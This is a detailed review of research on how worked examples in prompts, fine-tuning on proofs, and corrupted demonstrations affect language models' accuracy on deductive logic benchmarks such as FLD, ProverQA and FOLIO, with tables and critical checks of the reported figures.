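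GPT-4o's gain on FLD came mostly from the "unknown" problems. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy by proof length for the 1,000 problems with a proof or disproof, and subtracting these from the total gives the number of "unknown" problems each prompt got right:

| GPT-4o, correct answers on FLD | Proved or disproved (of 1,000) | Unknown (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 533 | 50 |
| Instruction to reason | 582 | 13 |
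| Few-shot | 593 | 48 |

Instructing GPT-4o to reason helped it solve 49 more problems that had an answer, but made it much worse at recognizing when a problem had none. Adding examples produced 46 more correct answers. Only 11 of these were on problems that had an answer, and the other 35 were correct uses of "unknown", which restored most of the ability the model had lost. The examples seem to have taught the model more about when to use that label than about how to prove things.

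Qwen's figures on FLD contradict each other. In the breakdown by proof length, the few-shot prompt scores below the plain instruction in every range and averages 40.1%. Even if Qwen had answered all 100 "unknown" problems correctly, its total would be 45.5%, not the reported 53.2%. At least one set of numbers must be wrong, so we can't tell whether examples helped Qwen on this test. Its gains of 3.0 points on FOLIO and 0.7 on PrOntoQA are small enough to be chance, so the only remaining evidence that examples helped is its 7.0-point gain on Multi-LogiEval.

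Zhou and colleagues also checked the proofs that models wrote with the few-shot prompt, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the premises cited for each step imply its conclusion. Every step was valid in only 7.6% of GPT-4o's proofs, 10.1% of Qwen's and 4.5% of Llama's. GPT-4.1-mini's judgments matched a human check more than 98% of the time. With a 2% error rate per step, a flawless ten-step proof would still pass about 82% of the time, so judging errors can't explain such low figures. The standard is strict, since a step that relies on a premise without citing it counts as invalid. Even so, with worked proofs in the prompt, these models evidently rarely wrote rigorous proofs. Zhou and colleagues didn't run the same check on outputs from the other two prompts, so the examples may have improved the proofs somewhat.

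More elaborate prompting did not reliably beat plain examples. Selection-Inference, which alternates between choosing relevant facts and drawing one conclusion from them, raised Llama to 48.5% on FLD but lowered GPT-4o to 51.9%. Logic-LM, which has the model translate the problem for a logic solver, took Llama to 77.6% on PrOntoQA and dropped Qwen to 27.1% on Multi-LogiEval.

### Eight worked proofs for newer models

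Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested newer models with a more careful design. They gave twelve models, including the recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, problems from ProverQA, whose difficulty levels correspond to different numbers of hops. The prompts contained either no examples or eight worked ones. They repeated the few-shot runs five times, randomly varying the examples, and averaged the results.

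| ProverQA accuracy | Medium: none → eight examples | Gain | Hard: none → eight examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 72.9% | +15.6 | 53.0% → 57.8% | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.3% → 87.2% | +12.9 | 58.3% → 75.0% | +16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.3% → 72.3% | +3.0 | 55.0% → 63.4% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.0% → 88.3% | +5.3 | 56.5% → 74.5% | +18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.7% → 90.6% | +10.9 | 62.5% → 78.2% | +15.7 |
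| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.0% → 86.8% | +4.8 | 59.3% → 75.2% | +15.9 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 67.5% → 76.1% | +8.6 | 49.0% → 52.6% | +3.6 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 65.5% → 85.2% | +19.7 | 61.5% → 70.2% | +8.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.2% → 91.5% | +1.3 | 87.3% → 85.9% | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 59.5% → 69.3% | +9.8 | 45.5% → 44.7% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% → 86.9% | +3.1 | 73.3% → 71.5% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.0% → 92.1% | +3.1 | 82.0% → 87.1% | +5.1 |

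The scores without examples are all consistent with 400 questions per level, so a change of less than about 6 points for a single model could be due to chance. Many of the gains are much larger. On the Easy set, which the table omits, every model gained between 1 and 15 points.

The strongest recent models gained least from worked examples. Gemma-4-31B changed by about a point in either direction, and Qwen3.5-27B gained 3 to 5 points. Both already scored about 90% on Medium, which left little to gain. On Hard, Qwen3.5-9B gained nothing, although its score of 73.3% without examples left room to improve. The older Qwen2.5-72B, which has eight times as many parameters, scored about the same with eight examples.

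The smallest models also gained little on Hard. The large gains, 16 to 18 points, were in Llama-3.1-70B and the three larger Qwen2.5 models, which all scored around 60% without examples. These gains may reflect elicitation, meaning that the four models could already do much of the reasoning but needed examples to do it fully, while the newest models do it without examples and the smallest can't do it at all. However, procedure learning would produce the same pattern if the smallest models were too weak to learn a method from eight proofs.

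Worked examples evidently still help models that have already been trained on deduction. The Qwen2.5 models, whose instruction tuning included logic queries, gained 8 to 18 points on Hard.

### What the prompt without examples asked for

The gains depend on what the models did without examples. Qiu and colleagues told the model to reply in JSON with a "reasoning" field followed by an "answer" field. They print this instruction only in the few-shot prompt, but they state that they kept the instruction text the same throughout, so the prompt without examples presumably included it. If so, the baseline is a form of zero-shot chain of thought, and the gains are Ck minus C0.

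They also turned off the thinking mode of the Qwen3.5 models, which would otherwise write a long chain of thought before replying. They mention no such setting for Gemma 4. All models could write up to 2,048 tokens, enough for a proof of ordinary length in the reasoning field.

A model told to fill in a field called "reasoning" could write one vague sentence or a full proof. The worked examples show it what to write. Each one states a fact, the rule that applies to it and the conclusion, and repeats these steps until it reaches the answer. Lee and colleagues found that asking for JSON could lower a model's score on logic puzzles by 8 points or more, so some of the gain on ProverQA may come from offsetting that loss.

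The scoring could also have favored prompts with examples. Qiu and colleagues' program read the answer from the JSON, and if that failed, it took the first character that looked like an option letter, such as A, B or C. If the program matched letters loosely, an output that began with "Alice is diligent" and never completed its JSON might have counted as answer A. They don't report how often the program used this fallback. The larger models should rarely fail to write valid JSON, so the fallback is unlikely to explain gains of 16 points, but it could have affected the smaller models' scores.

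### Correct examples with distracting facts

Qiu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a correct example can do harm. They added irrelevant facts to the questions in the worked examples, then shuffled the premises. For example, if a problem stated that Alice is a famous musician, they might add that Bob is one too. The proofs and answers stayed the same, so every example was still correct, and the question the model had to answer did not change.

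| ProverQA, Hard | No examples | Eight ordinary examples | Eight altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

Altering the examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 5.9 points, leaving it slightly below its score with no examples, a difference too small to mean much. The other older models also lost several points but kept more than half of their gain from the examples. Averaged over all twelve models, ordinary examples added 7.7 points on Hard and altered ones added 5.0. On Easy, altering the examples made almost no difference. On logic, altering the examples mostly made them less helpful rather than harmful, a weaker result than the paper's title suggests.

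Qiu and colleagues explain the losses by separating an example's correctness from its utility. They define an example's utility as the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it, so a correct example has negative utility if the model does better when someone removes it. In their account, the model uses the whole set of examples to form a hypothesis h about what it is dealing with, including which facts matter and what a solution looks like. Its answer y to a question x, given examples D, is then roughly an average over the possible hypotheses:

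p(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ p(y | x, h) q(h | D) dh

q(h | D) is how strongly the examples D support each hypothesis h. Altered examples shift that support towards hypotheses that suit altered questions, and the size of the shift depends on m, the total weight the model puts on altered examples. If the model weights eight examples equally and four are altered, m is 0.5. Removing one altered example lowers m to 3/7, or about 0.43. If the error rate on ordinary questions rises with m, removing that example lowers the error rate, even though the example was correct.

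The algebra is sound, but it assumes that errors rise with m, which is what it needs to explain. Qiu and colleagues call the account an abstraction rather than a full description of the mechanism. It predicts that altered examples should help when the questions are altered in the same way. They tested this only on sentiment classification, where the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and an altered example might begin "I can't say". With 32 altered examples instead of ordinary ones, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.9% to 66.0% on ordinary reviews and rose from 62.6% to 85.6% on altered ones, as predicted. But Qwen3.5-2B fell on the altered reviews too, from 39.2% to 15.8%, and so did Gemma-4-2B.

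Qiu and colleagues did not run the matching test on logic, so it remains open whether examples with shuffled premises help with shuffled questions.

### The missing condition

Each of these four studies measured a different subset of the accuracies:

| | D0 | C0 | Dk | Ck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprague and colleagues, ContextHub | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | unclear | unclear | yes | yes |
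| Zhou and colleagues | no (steps allowed) | yes | no | yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | no | yes (in JSON) | no | yes |

Without a few-shot direct (Dk) condition, a study can't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of having examples at all. An example from ProverQA shows the model a proof, but also the JSON layout, the kind of question to expect and when to answer "Uncertain". Any of these could have caused Qwen2.5-14B's 18-point gain on Hard.

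Adding Dk would only partly solve the problem. Answer-only examples also encourage a model to answer immediately, so part of the 24-point difference between Dk and Ck on ContextHub comes from writing out steps. A cleaner comparison would keep the answer-only examples and add an instruction to reason step by step before answering. If models did as well with this prompt as with full worked examples, the proofs in the examples would be unnecessary, and the gain would come from the format and the labels. None of the four studies reports results for this prompt on a deduction benchmark.

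## Models tuned on proofs or trained to reason

Solved proofs can serve as worked examples in a prompt or as training data. A prompt rarely holds more than about ten proofs, while training can use thousands and changes the model's parameters. Training has beaten worked examples by a wide margin on problems like those in the training set, but its lead has often been small on other logic tests.

### Ten proofs in the prompt or 30,000 in training

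Morishita and colleagues compared prompting with worked examples to training on proofs when they introduced FLD. They gave three language models ten solved problems and an instruction to reason step by step, and repeated the test with ten different sets of examples. They also trained T5, a much smaller Google model, on 30,000 problems. T5 wrote one proof step at a time, naming the facts it combined and stating what followed from them. One version of the test had proofs up to three levels deep, and a harder one up to eight.

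| | Correct proofs, up to 3 levels | Correct labels, up to 3 levels | Correct proofs, up to 8 levels | Correct labels, up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on 30,000 problems | 75.8% | 91.6% | 44.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 12.8% | 52.4% | 3.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, ten examples | 0.0% | 35.8% | 2.0% | 37.6% |
| LongAlpaca-13B, ten examples | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% | 19.6% |
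| Random guessing | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

GPT-4 gave the right label about half the time but wrote a correct proof for only one problem in eight. Morishita and colleagues read its outputs and found conclusions that didn't follow from the facts it cited, proofs that relied on irrelevant facts, and misread double negations. GPT-4 also rarely answered "unknown", even when the facts neither proved nor disproved the claim.

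The comparison favors T5. Its training and test problems came from the same program, so it had 30,000 examples from which to learn the rules, sentence templates and proof notation, while GPT-4 had ten. Ten worked proofs were not enough for GPT-4, which scored 12.8%, but how much they helped is unknown because Morishita and colleagues did not test it without examples.

### The same model, prompted and tuned

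Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison by prompting and tuning the same two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tuning either model on their 12,700 FLD and PrOntoQA problems took about two hours on four graphics processors. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of four styles of written solution, one in plain English and three in logical notation, and the English solutions worked best overall.

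| | FLD | PrOntoQA | *Multi-LogiEval* | *FOLIO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, worked examples | 41.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% | 46.5% |
| Llama, tuned on English proofs | 67.5% | 99.6% | 71.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, worked examples | 53.2% | 91.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen, tuned on English proofs | 71.0% | 97.4% | 64.3% | about 62% |

On FLD, Llama scored 31.7% with a direct prompt. Tuning raised that score by 36 points, to 67.5%, compared with a gain of 9 points from worked examples. The breakdown by proof length doesn't quite match the tuned total. It implies that the tuned Llama solved 633 of the 1,000 problems that have a proof or disproof, so reaching 67.5% would take 109 correct answers on the 100 "unknown" problems. The discrepancy is about one point, too small to affect the comparison.

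The tuned Llama scored 89.5% on proofs of up to three steps but 46.0% on proofs of 16 to 19 steps, which were longer than any it had trained on. The answer to every problem in that longest group is "proved" or "disproved", so guessing between the two would give 50%. Accuracy dropped less, from 72.0% on the shortest proofs to 62.5% on the longest, for a copy of Llama that Zhou and colleagues trained on logical notation, with the irrelevant facts removed from its training problems.

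Tuning also changed the proofs. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of solutions in which every step was valid, relevant (a later step used its conclusion), and atomic.

| | All steps valid | All steps relevant | All steps atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, worked examples | 4.5% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama, tuned on English proofs | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama, tuned on full logical notation | 35.0% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
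| Qwen, worked examples | 10.1% | 35.1% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, tuned on English proofs | 27.6% | 5.4% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, worked examples | 13.1% | 33.8% | 5.7% |

After tuning on English proofs, Llama wrote fully valid solutions nine times as often, but more of its solutions contained irrelevant steps. An irrelevant step such as "Rex is blue" is a smaller fault than an invalid one, because the proof can still reach the right conclusion. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model reasoning in English may add exploratory steps when it is unsure which inference will help.

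They also tested whether tuning made the answer predictable earlier in Llama's proofs. A simple classifier, trained to predict the right label from Llama's internal activations at each point in proofs of 10 to 20 steps, could do so about 8.0 steps before the end for the original model and 8.5 steps before the end for the tuned one. Tuning therefore seems to have improved how Llama writes proofs, with little effect on any shortcut to the answer. Another classifier, which predicted whether a given step could come next, improved from 32.0% to 51.5% for Llama but only from 43.3% to 44.3% for Qwen.

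### How far the gain carries

The tuned models had not trained on *Multi-LogiEval* or *FOLIO*, and their advantage there was uneven. On *Multi-LogiEval*, the tuned Llama beat Llama with worked examples by 12 points, but for Qwen the difference was 3 points, which could easily be chance on 390 questions. On *FOLIO*, whose problems were written by people, the tuned Llama got only about five more questions right than the original with a direct prompt, and Qwen did worse after tuning than with examples. Across these two tests, Qwen did about as well with a short prompt as it did after tuning on 12,700 problems. The *FOLIO* scores are hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' view that their transfer results are a sign of genuine logical reasoning.

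Morishita and colleagues studied transfer in more detail with T5. They trained it on one collection of proofs, then briefly on 300 problems from another, and tested it on the second. They call this "few-shot" transfer, but the 300 examples were training data, not part of a prompt. RuleTaker, an older collection, uses only a couple of rules for "if" statements, while FLD uses about ten. When trained first on RuleTaker, T5 proved 54.5% of the problems in a simplified version of FLD, no better than the 54.7% it proved after training on the 300 problems alone. Training first on the simplified FLD raised scores on RuleTaker's problems from 70.1% to 76.7% on one set and from 56.1% to 85.0% on another.

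The number of rules also affects how well training works on long proofs. If a proof can use any of A rules at each of d levels, there are very roughly Aᵈ possible proof shapes. With eight levels, that is 256 shapes for two rules and 100 million for ten. When the problems used only the two "if" rules, T5 proved 36.1% of the eight-level problems after training on proofs of up to three levels, and 37.7% after training on proofs of up to eight. With FLD's full set of rules, even after training on eight-level proofs, T5 proved 23.7% of the three-level problems, 7.5% of the four-level problems and about 1% of the eight-level problems.

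The gains were small on reasoning that people wrote. EntailmentBank is a set of science questions with human-written proofs, whose steps are looser than formal logic. Morishita and colleagues trained T5 on all of EntailmentBank's examples, with and without FLD training beforehand. FLD training raised proof accuracy on the three tasks by 1.4 to 2.4 points, about as much as RuleTaker training did.

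The same group later built a more varied corpus and used it to train much larger models. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024) concludes that this training "substantially enhances" state-of-the-art models. Smaller efforts have had mixed results. In *LogiNumSynth* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues trained two small models on generated problems that combine deduction with arithmetic, then tested them on four existing deduction benchmarks. Qwen3-1.7B improved by 4.9 points on average and by 10.2 on *FOLIO*. Llama-3.2-1B improved by 0.5 points on average and by a single question on *FOLIO*.

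*SynLogic* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 base models on 35 kinds of generated puzzles, such as Sudoku and working out who is lying. An output earned a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and it followed the required layout, and 0 otherwise. Because this teaches the format along with the reasoning, gains over the base model are weak evidence of better reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 11.6% to 48.1% on KOR-Bench, a benchmark of puzzles that need little outside knowledge, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 38.6%. On BBEH, a harder collection of reasoning tasks, the puzzle-trained model scored 8.0%, below the instruction-tuned version's 12.4%. The 32-billion-parameter puzzle-trained model beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on both.

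KOR-Bench and BBEH also include some of the same kinds of puzzles as the training set, although the team found no identical problems. The cleanest test of transfer compares two 32-billion-parameter models trained for the same number of steps, one on mathematics and code and the other on those plus puzzles. Adding the puzzles raised the BBEH score from 18.5% to 28.6% and the KOR-Bench score from 58.6% to 65.0%. The score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test that contains none of these puzzles, rose from 55.2% to 57.5%.

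### Worked examples after tuning

It is unclear whether worked examples still help a model that has trained on proofs. Zhou and colleagues report no scores for their tuned models with examples in the prompt, the *SynLogic* team ran every test zero-shot, and Liu and colleagues give each tuned model one score per benchmark. A direct test would measure the original and the tuned model with and without examples, and then compute

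(Ck − C0) for the tuned model − (Ck − C0) for the original model

A negative result would mean that the model had already learned from tuning some of what it would learn from the examples. That seems likely on FLD, where a tuned model has learned the labels, the layout and the rules. On *FOLIO*, where tuning barely helped Llama, the model would have more left to learn from examples. Examples could also make results worse if their style clashed with that of the training proofs.

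The closest evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues' tests on ProverQA, a benchmark by Qi and colleagues. Worked proofs still helped the Qwen2.5 models there, although Alibaba's instruction tuning had included logic queries. That tuning also covered many other subjects, so it was much less focused on logic than tuning on thousands of formal proofs.

### Long solutions for reasoning models

Reinforcement learning also makes models write more. During training, the *SynLogic* models' outputs grew to average about 2,500 tokens for the smaller model and 4,000 for the larger, and increasingly contained phrases such as "recheck" and "think again". A model that already writes long solutions with checks may gain little from a short worked example. Cheng and colleagues found that in mathematics, even worked examples written by stronger models rarely beat a plain instruction.

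Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether long, high-quality solutions would do better. Their examples came from a public collection of 114,000 problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, they put the most similar problems in the prompt with their full solutions. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two DeepSeek models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had been trained on R1's outputs, but not R1 itself.

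The examples lowered accuracy for every model on both tests. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, one example lowered it by 1 to 5 points and three by 4 to 8. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, but Wang, Liang and colleagues averaged five runs and the drop was consistent.

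They explain the harm by splitting the model's output into a chain of thought z and an answer y. With examples D in the prompt and a question x, the probability of the output is

p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

The examples can therefore mislead the model both while it reasons and when it states the answer. Wang, Liang and colleagues describe two failures, mainly through individual cases.

In a failure called semantic misleading, the model treats a new question as the same problem as a similar-looking example and copies its steps. In one AIME question, the task was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved example used the same digits to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18. The model then concluded that the digits in the odd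 positions and the digits in the even positions must each add up to 18.

Wang, Liang and colleagues present this as a mistake, but the conclusion is correct. A number is divisible by 11 if the two sums of its alternate digits differ by a multiple of 11. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits from 1 to 8 add up to at least 10. Both sums are therefore 18. The model may well have copied the idea, but if it got the question wrong, there must be another cause, perhaps that it did not require the last digit to be even.

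The other failure, strategy transfer, is clearer. In one question, eight people choose from a row of sixteen chairs so that nobody sits next to two other people. The retrieved example handled a seating rule by listing forbidden neighbors, and listing forbidden groups of three would have worked here. Instead, the model assumed that no two people could sit side by side. That rule allows only 9 arrangements, while the correct one allows 2,907.

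Some of the harm might also come from the models running out of space to reason. The retrieved AIME solutions averaged about 6,900 tokens including their final answers, and the models had a limit of about 32,000 tokens. If that limit covered both the prompt and the output, as it usually does, three average examples would have left only about 11,000 tokens for the model's own reasoning. The GPQA examples were less than half as long, and the losses on GPQA were smaller. Wang, Liang and colleagues do not test this explanation, and it can't account for all of the harm, since a single example also lowered scores.

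### Turning the examples into advice

Their simplest remedy is to let the model reason with the examples in the prompt, then remove them before it writes its answer. This beat the ordinary one-example prompt but not the prompt without examples. Their fuller method, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the worked solution away from the new question for longer:

1. The model compares the example question with the new question, without solving either.
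2. It reads the example's solution and lists the strategies that could carry over.
3. It solves the new question using that list, without the example's solution in front of it.

An extended version then has the model criticize and revise its reasoning up to three times. Because these steps take more computation, Wang, Liang and colleagues also had models solve the question 3 or 32 times and take the most common answer. Solving it 3 times uses roughly as many passes as the basic method, and solving it 32 times uses roughly as many as the extended one.

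| AIME 2025 | No examples | Insight-to-Solve | Most common of 3 | Extended version | Most common of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 36.0% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

On AIME, Insight-to-Solve beat the prompt without examples on all three models. But the basic version was only 1 to 3 points ahead of a vote over three attempts, and a vote over 32 attempts beat the extended version on all three. Much of the gain could therefore come from the extra computation rather than the examples. On GPQA, the extended version beat the vote over 32 attempts on two of the three models.

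### DeepSeek-R1 on logic problems

These questions come from mathematics and science. On logic, Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 itself, with the same prompts as the other models in their study:

| DeepSeek-R1 | FLD | *FOLIO* | *Multi-LogiEval* | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77.2% | 75.9% | 81.8% | 100% |
| Instruction to reason | 77.6% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 100% |
| Worked examples | 77.3% | 81.8% | 84.6% | 99.4% |

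Worked examples made almost no difference on FLD and PrOntoQA and helped slightly on the other two datasets. On FOLIO, they led to only six more correct answers than the instruction to reason.

The FLD scores are equal because two opposite changes cancel out. With a direct prompt, R1 solved about 821 of the 1,000 problems that have a proof or disproof, and about 28 of the 100 "unknown" ones. With worked examples it solved 789 and 61. The examples showed R1 when to answer "unknown", much as they did for GPT-4o, but it solved about that many fewer of the other problems. Of the 32 problems lost, 23 needed proofs of 12 or more steps, where accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.0%. A drop of that size on 400 problems is just within the range of chance, but it is the only sign in these results that examples may hurt a reasoning model on long deductions.

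Liu and colleagues tested 29 models on their mixed logic and arithmetic problems, with no worked examples and with three. Each problem gives numerical values for people's attributes and rules for deriving new values from them. The table shows accuracy for some of the larger models, averaged over four difficulty levels.

| | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96.35% | 96.85% |
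| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.60% | 95.65% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.40% | 77.75% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 84.00% | 84.10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.00% | 79.80% |
| GPT-4o | 67.30% | 69.60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.90% | 42.20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.80% | 52.80% |

The examples did not affect the two strongest reasoning models, but DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart, lost almost 9 points with them, and Qwen2.5-14B lost 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that examples can distract a model from a complex problem. Worked proofs raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on hard ProverQA problems by 18 points, so examples can greatly help a model on one logic test and hurt its score on another.

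Several differences could explain why examples harmed the models in *From Harm to Help* but not R1 on logic. R1 is far larger, and larger models may be better at ignoring a misleading example. The examples also differed, since Zhou and colleagues used written-out proofs rather than transcripts of thousands of tokens. Every FLD problem calls for the same method, so a model can succeed by imitating a worked proof closely, whereas each AIME question needs its own idea. A logic example also shows how to use "unknown", and AIME has no such convention. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

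### What developers have advised

According to Wang, Liang and colleagues, DeepSeek warned in its 2025 report on R1 that the usual few-shot prompts could lower the model's performance, and so evaluated R1 without examples. They also cite OpenAI's guide for its reasoning models, which as of August 2025 recommended against chain-of-thought prompts.

OpenAI's recommendation is about telling a model to reason step by step, which a reasoning model does anyway, while DeepSeek's is about solved examples. R1's results on logic fit DeepSeek's advice reasonably well, since examples helped it little overall. They don't support a rule against examples, which can still show the model an unfamiliar set of labels or an output format. Both recommendations date from 2025 and covered models that the companies have since replaced.

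### Benchmarks with no room left

Many logic benchmarks have become too easy to show whether examples help strong models. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...*, tested four leading models of 2025 on three of them. They used the five-hop problems from PrOntoQA, 600 problems from ProofWriter, which asks about short lists of facts and rules, and 300 ordering puzzles. All four models scored 100% on PrOntoQA, with or without worked examples, and at least 98.9% on the puzzles. Only ProofWriter left any visible room:

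| ProofWriter | Instruction to reason | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.60% | 99.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.40% | 97.67% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96.87% | 97.30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.43% | 97.33% |

With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 solved about six more of the 600 problems. It got about eight wrong without examples, so no prompt could have raised its score by more than 1.4 points.

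Wang, Seggoju and Paschke generated new problems in the style of ProverQA, with proofs of up to 17 steps, to find some that were still hard. Their prompt told the model to reason and gave no examples. The model was apparently GPT-5, whose mistakes they analyze.

| Steps in the proof | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% |

A reported figure of 62.2% is the last accuracy divided by the first. The overall scores understate the decline because the model remained very good at problems whose answer was "undetermined". On the longest problems, it got 94% of these right but recognized only 43% of the true statements and 29% of the false ones. On problems with a definite answer, accuracy fell from 93% at one or two steps to 36% at 14 to 17 steps.

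Wang, Seggoju and Paschke attribute most of the errors on long problems to faulty inferences and misread premises. Having the model translate the problem into logic for the solver Z3 raised accuracy on the longest problems to 73.7%. They also note that many models give no answer to complex questions, or an answer with no reasoning. A worked example might well fix missing reasoning, even if it could not prevent a faulty inference.

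These problems may be easier than a random sample of the same length, because the researchers discarded any problem on which a language model's answer disagreed with the solver's. Models newer than GPT-5 probably also stay accurate for more steps. Still, a score of 59% leaves plenty of room for worked examples to help or hurt, and Wang, Seggoju and Paschke tried them only on the three easy benchmarks. With 300 problems at each length, they could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points between two prompts, or somewhat less if they paired the results by question. Liu and colleagues also ran the hardest version of their problems without examples, and GPT-5-mini scored 54.75% and DeepSeek-R1 38.5%.

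## What happens when the worked steps are wrong or scrambled

Since 2022, several groups have deliberately corrupted the steps in worked examples to test how the examples work. If they teach a model how to deduce, examples with bad deductions should teach it nothing, or teach it to reason badly. If they only show the layout of an answer, or get the model to write out steps it could already do, bad examples should work nearly as well as good ones.

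Most of them compared examples with answers only (Dk), examples with correct steps (Ck) and examples with spoiled steps, whose accuracy we can call Cs. The share of the gain that survives the spoiling is

(Cs − Dk) / (Ck − Dk)

A share near 0 suggests that the model was learning a procedure from the steps. A share near 1 suggests that the examples helped by showing a format or by drawing out an ability the model already had. The share is negative if the model does worse with spoiled steps than with no steps.

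### Three spoiled versions of the Rex example

Suppose the Rex problem is now the worked example, and a question about some other creature comes after it. A solution with false inferences could read:

> Rex is a zorb, and no pell is heavy, so Rex is not a pell. Every lim is a pell, so Rex is not a lim. Every lim is blue, so Rex is not heavy. The answer is False.

Rex is in fact both a lim and a pell, and the last step doesn't follow from anything. But the solution is about Rex, uses the premises, gives the steps before the answer and ends with the correct label.

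The second version keeps the correct steps and reverses their order:

> No pell is heavy, so Rex is not heavy. Every lim is a pell, so Rex is a pell. Rex is a zorb, and every zorb is a lim, so Rex is a lim. The answer is False.

Every statement is true, but the first two steps each rely on a conclusion that comes later. The third version is a tidy proof about somebody else:

> Max is a fim, and every fim is a dax, so Max is a dax. Every dax is a gorp, so Max is a gorp. No gorp is loud, so Max is not loud. The answer is False.

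This has the right form and order, but neither Max nor gorps appear in the problem it is supposed to solve.

### Random labels

The first experiment of this kind used examples with answers but no worked steps. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 solved examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and scored each model in two ways. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

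Min, Lyu and colleagues found that other changes did more harm. When they replaced the examples' questions with random sentences from elsewhere, scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points. When they used random English words as labels and the model had to produce the label itself, scores fell by 5 to 16 points. When the examples no longer paired questions with labels, the models did about as badly as with no examples. The researchers concluded that the examples mostly showed the models which labels to expect, what the questions look like and how to lay out an answer.

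They warned that models might rely more on correct labels in synthetic tasks, which include most deduction benchmarks. The effect of random labels also varied between datasets. They lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases.

### Wrong steps

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) extended the idea to chain of thought in *Text and Patterns*. They put errors such as "5 + 3 = 7" into the worked steps and tested the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM on four tasks.

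| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | Answers only | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Share of gain surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.1% | 27.4% | 24.4% | 83% |
| Calculating dates | 31.6% | 45.2% | 44.8% | 97% |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0% | 60.6% | 64.8% | all |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 71.1% | 93.7% | 46.0% | none |

The sports task is the exception, and also the one most like deduction. The model has to judge whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The correct steps name the player's sport and the action's sport, and the sentence is plausible if they match. The wrong steps named the wrong sport for the action. With these steps, PaLM scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh think the errors confused the model about the task. PaLM may also have picked up the faulty rule, which would mean it was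 learning from the steps after all.

The best-known experiment is by Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They rewrote the steps by hand so that almost none of the reasoning was valid. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The invalid solution subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35, then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the problem, to get 39, the correct answer. Seven of the eight invalid solutions for GSM8K ended in the correct answer. They also made versions with the parts of each solution shuffled, and versions with steps about other people and other numbers.

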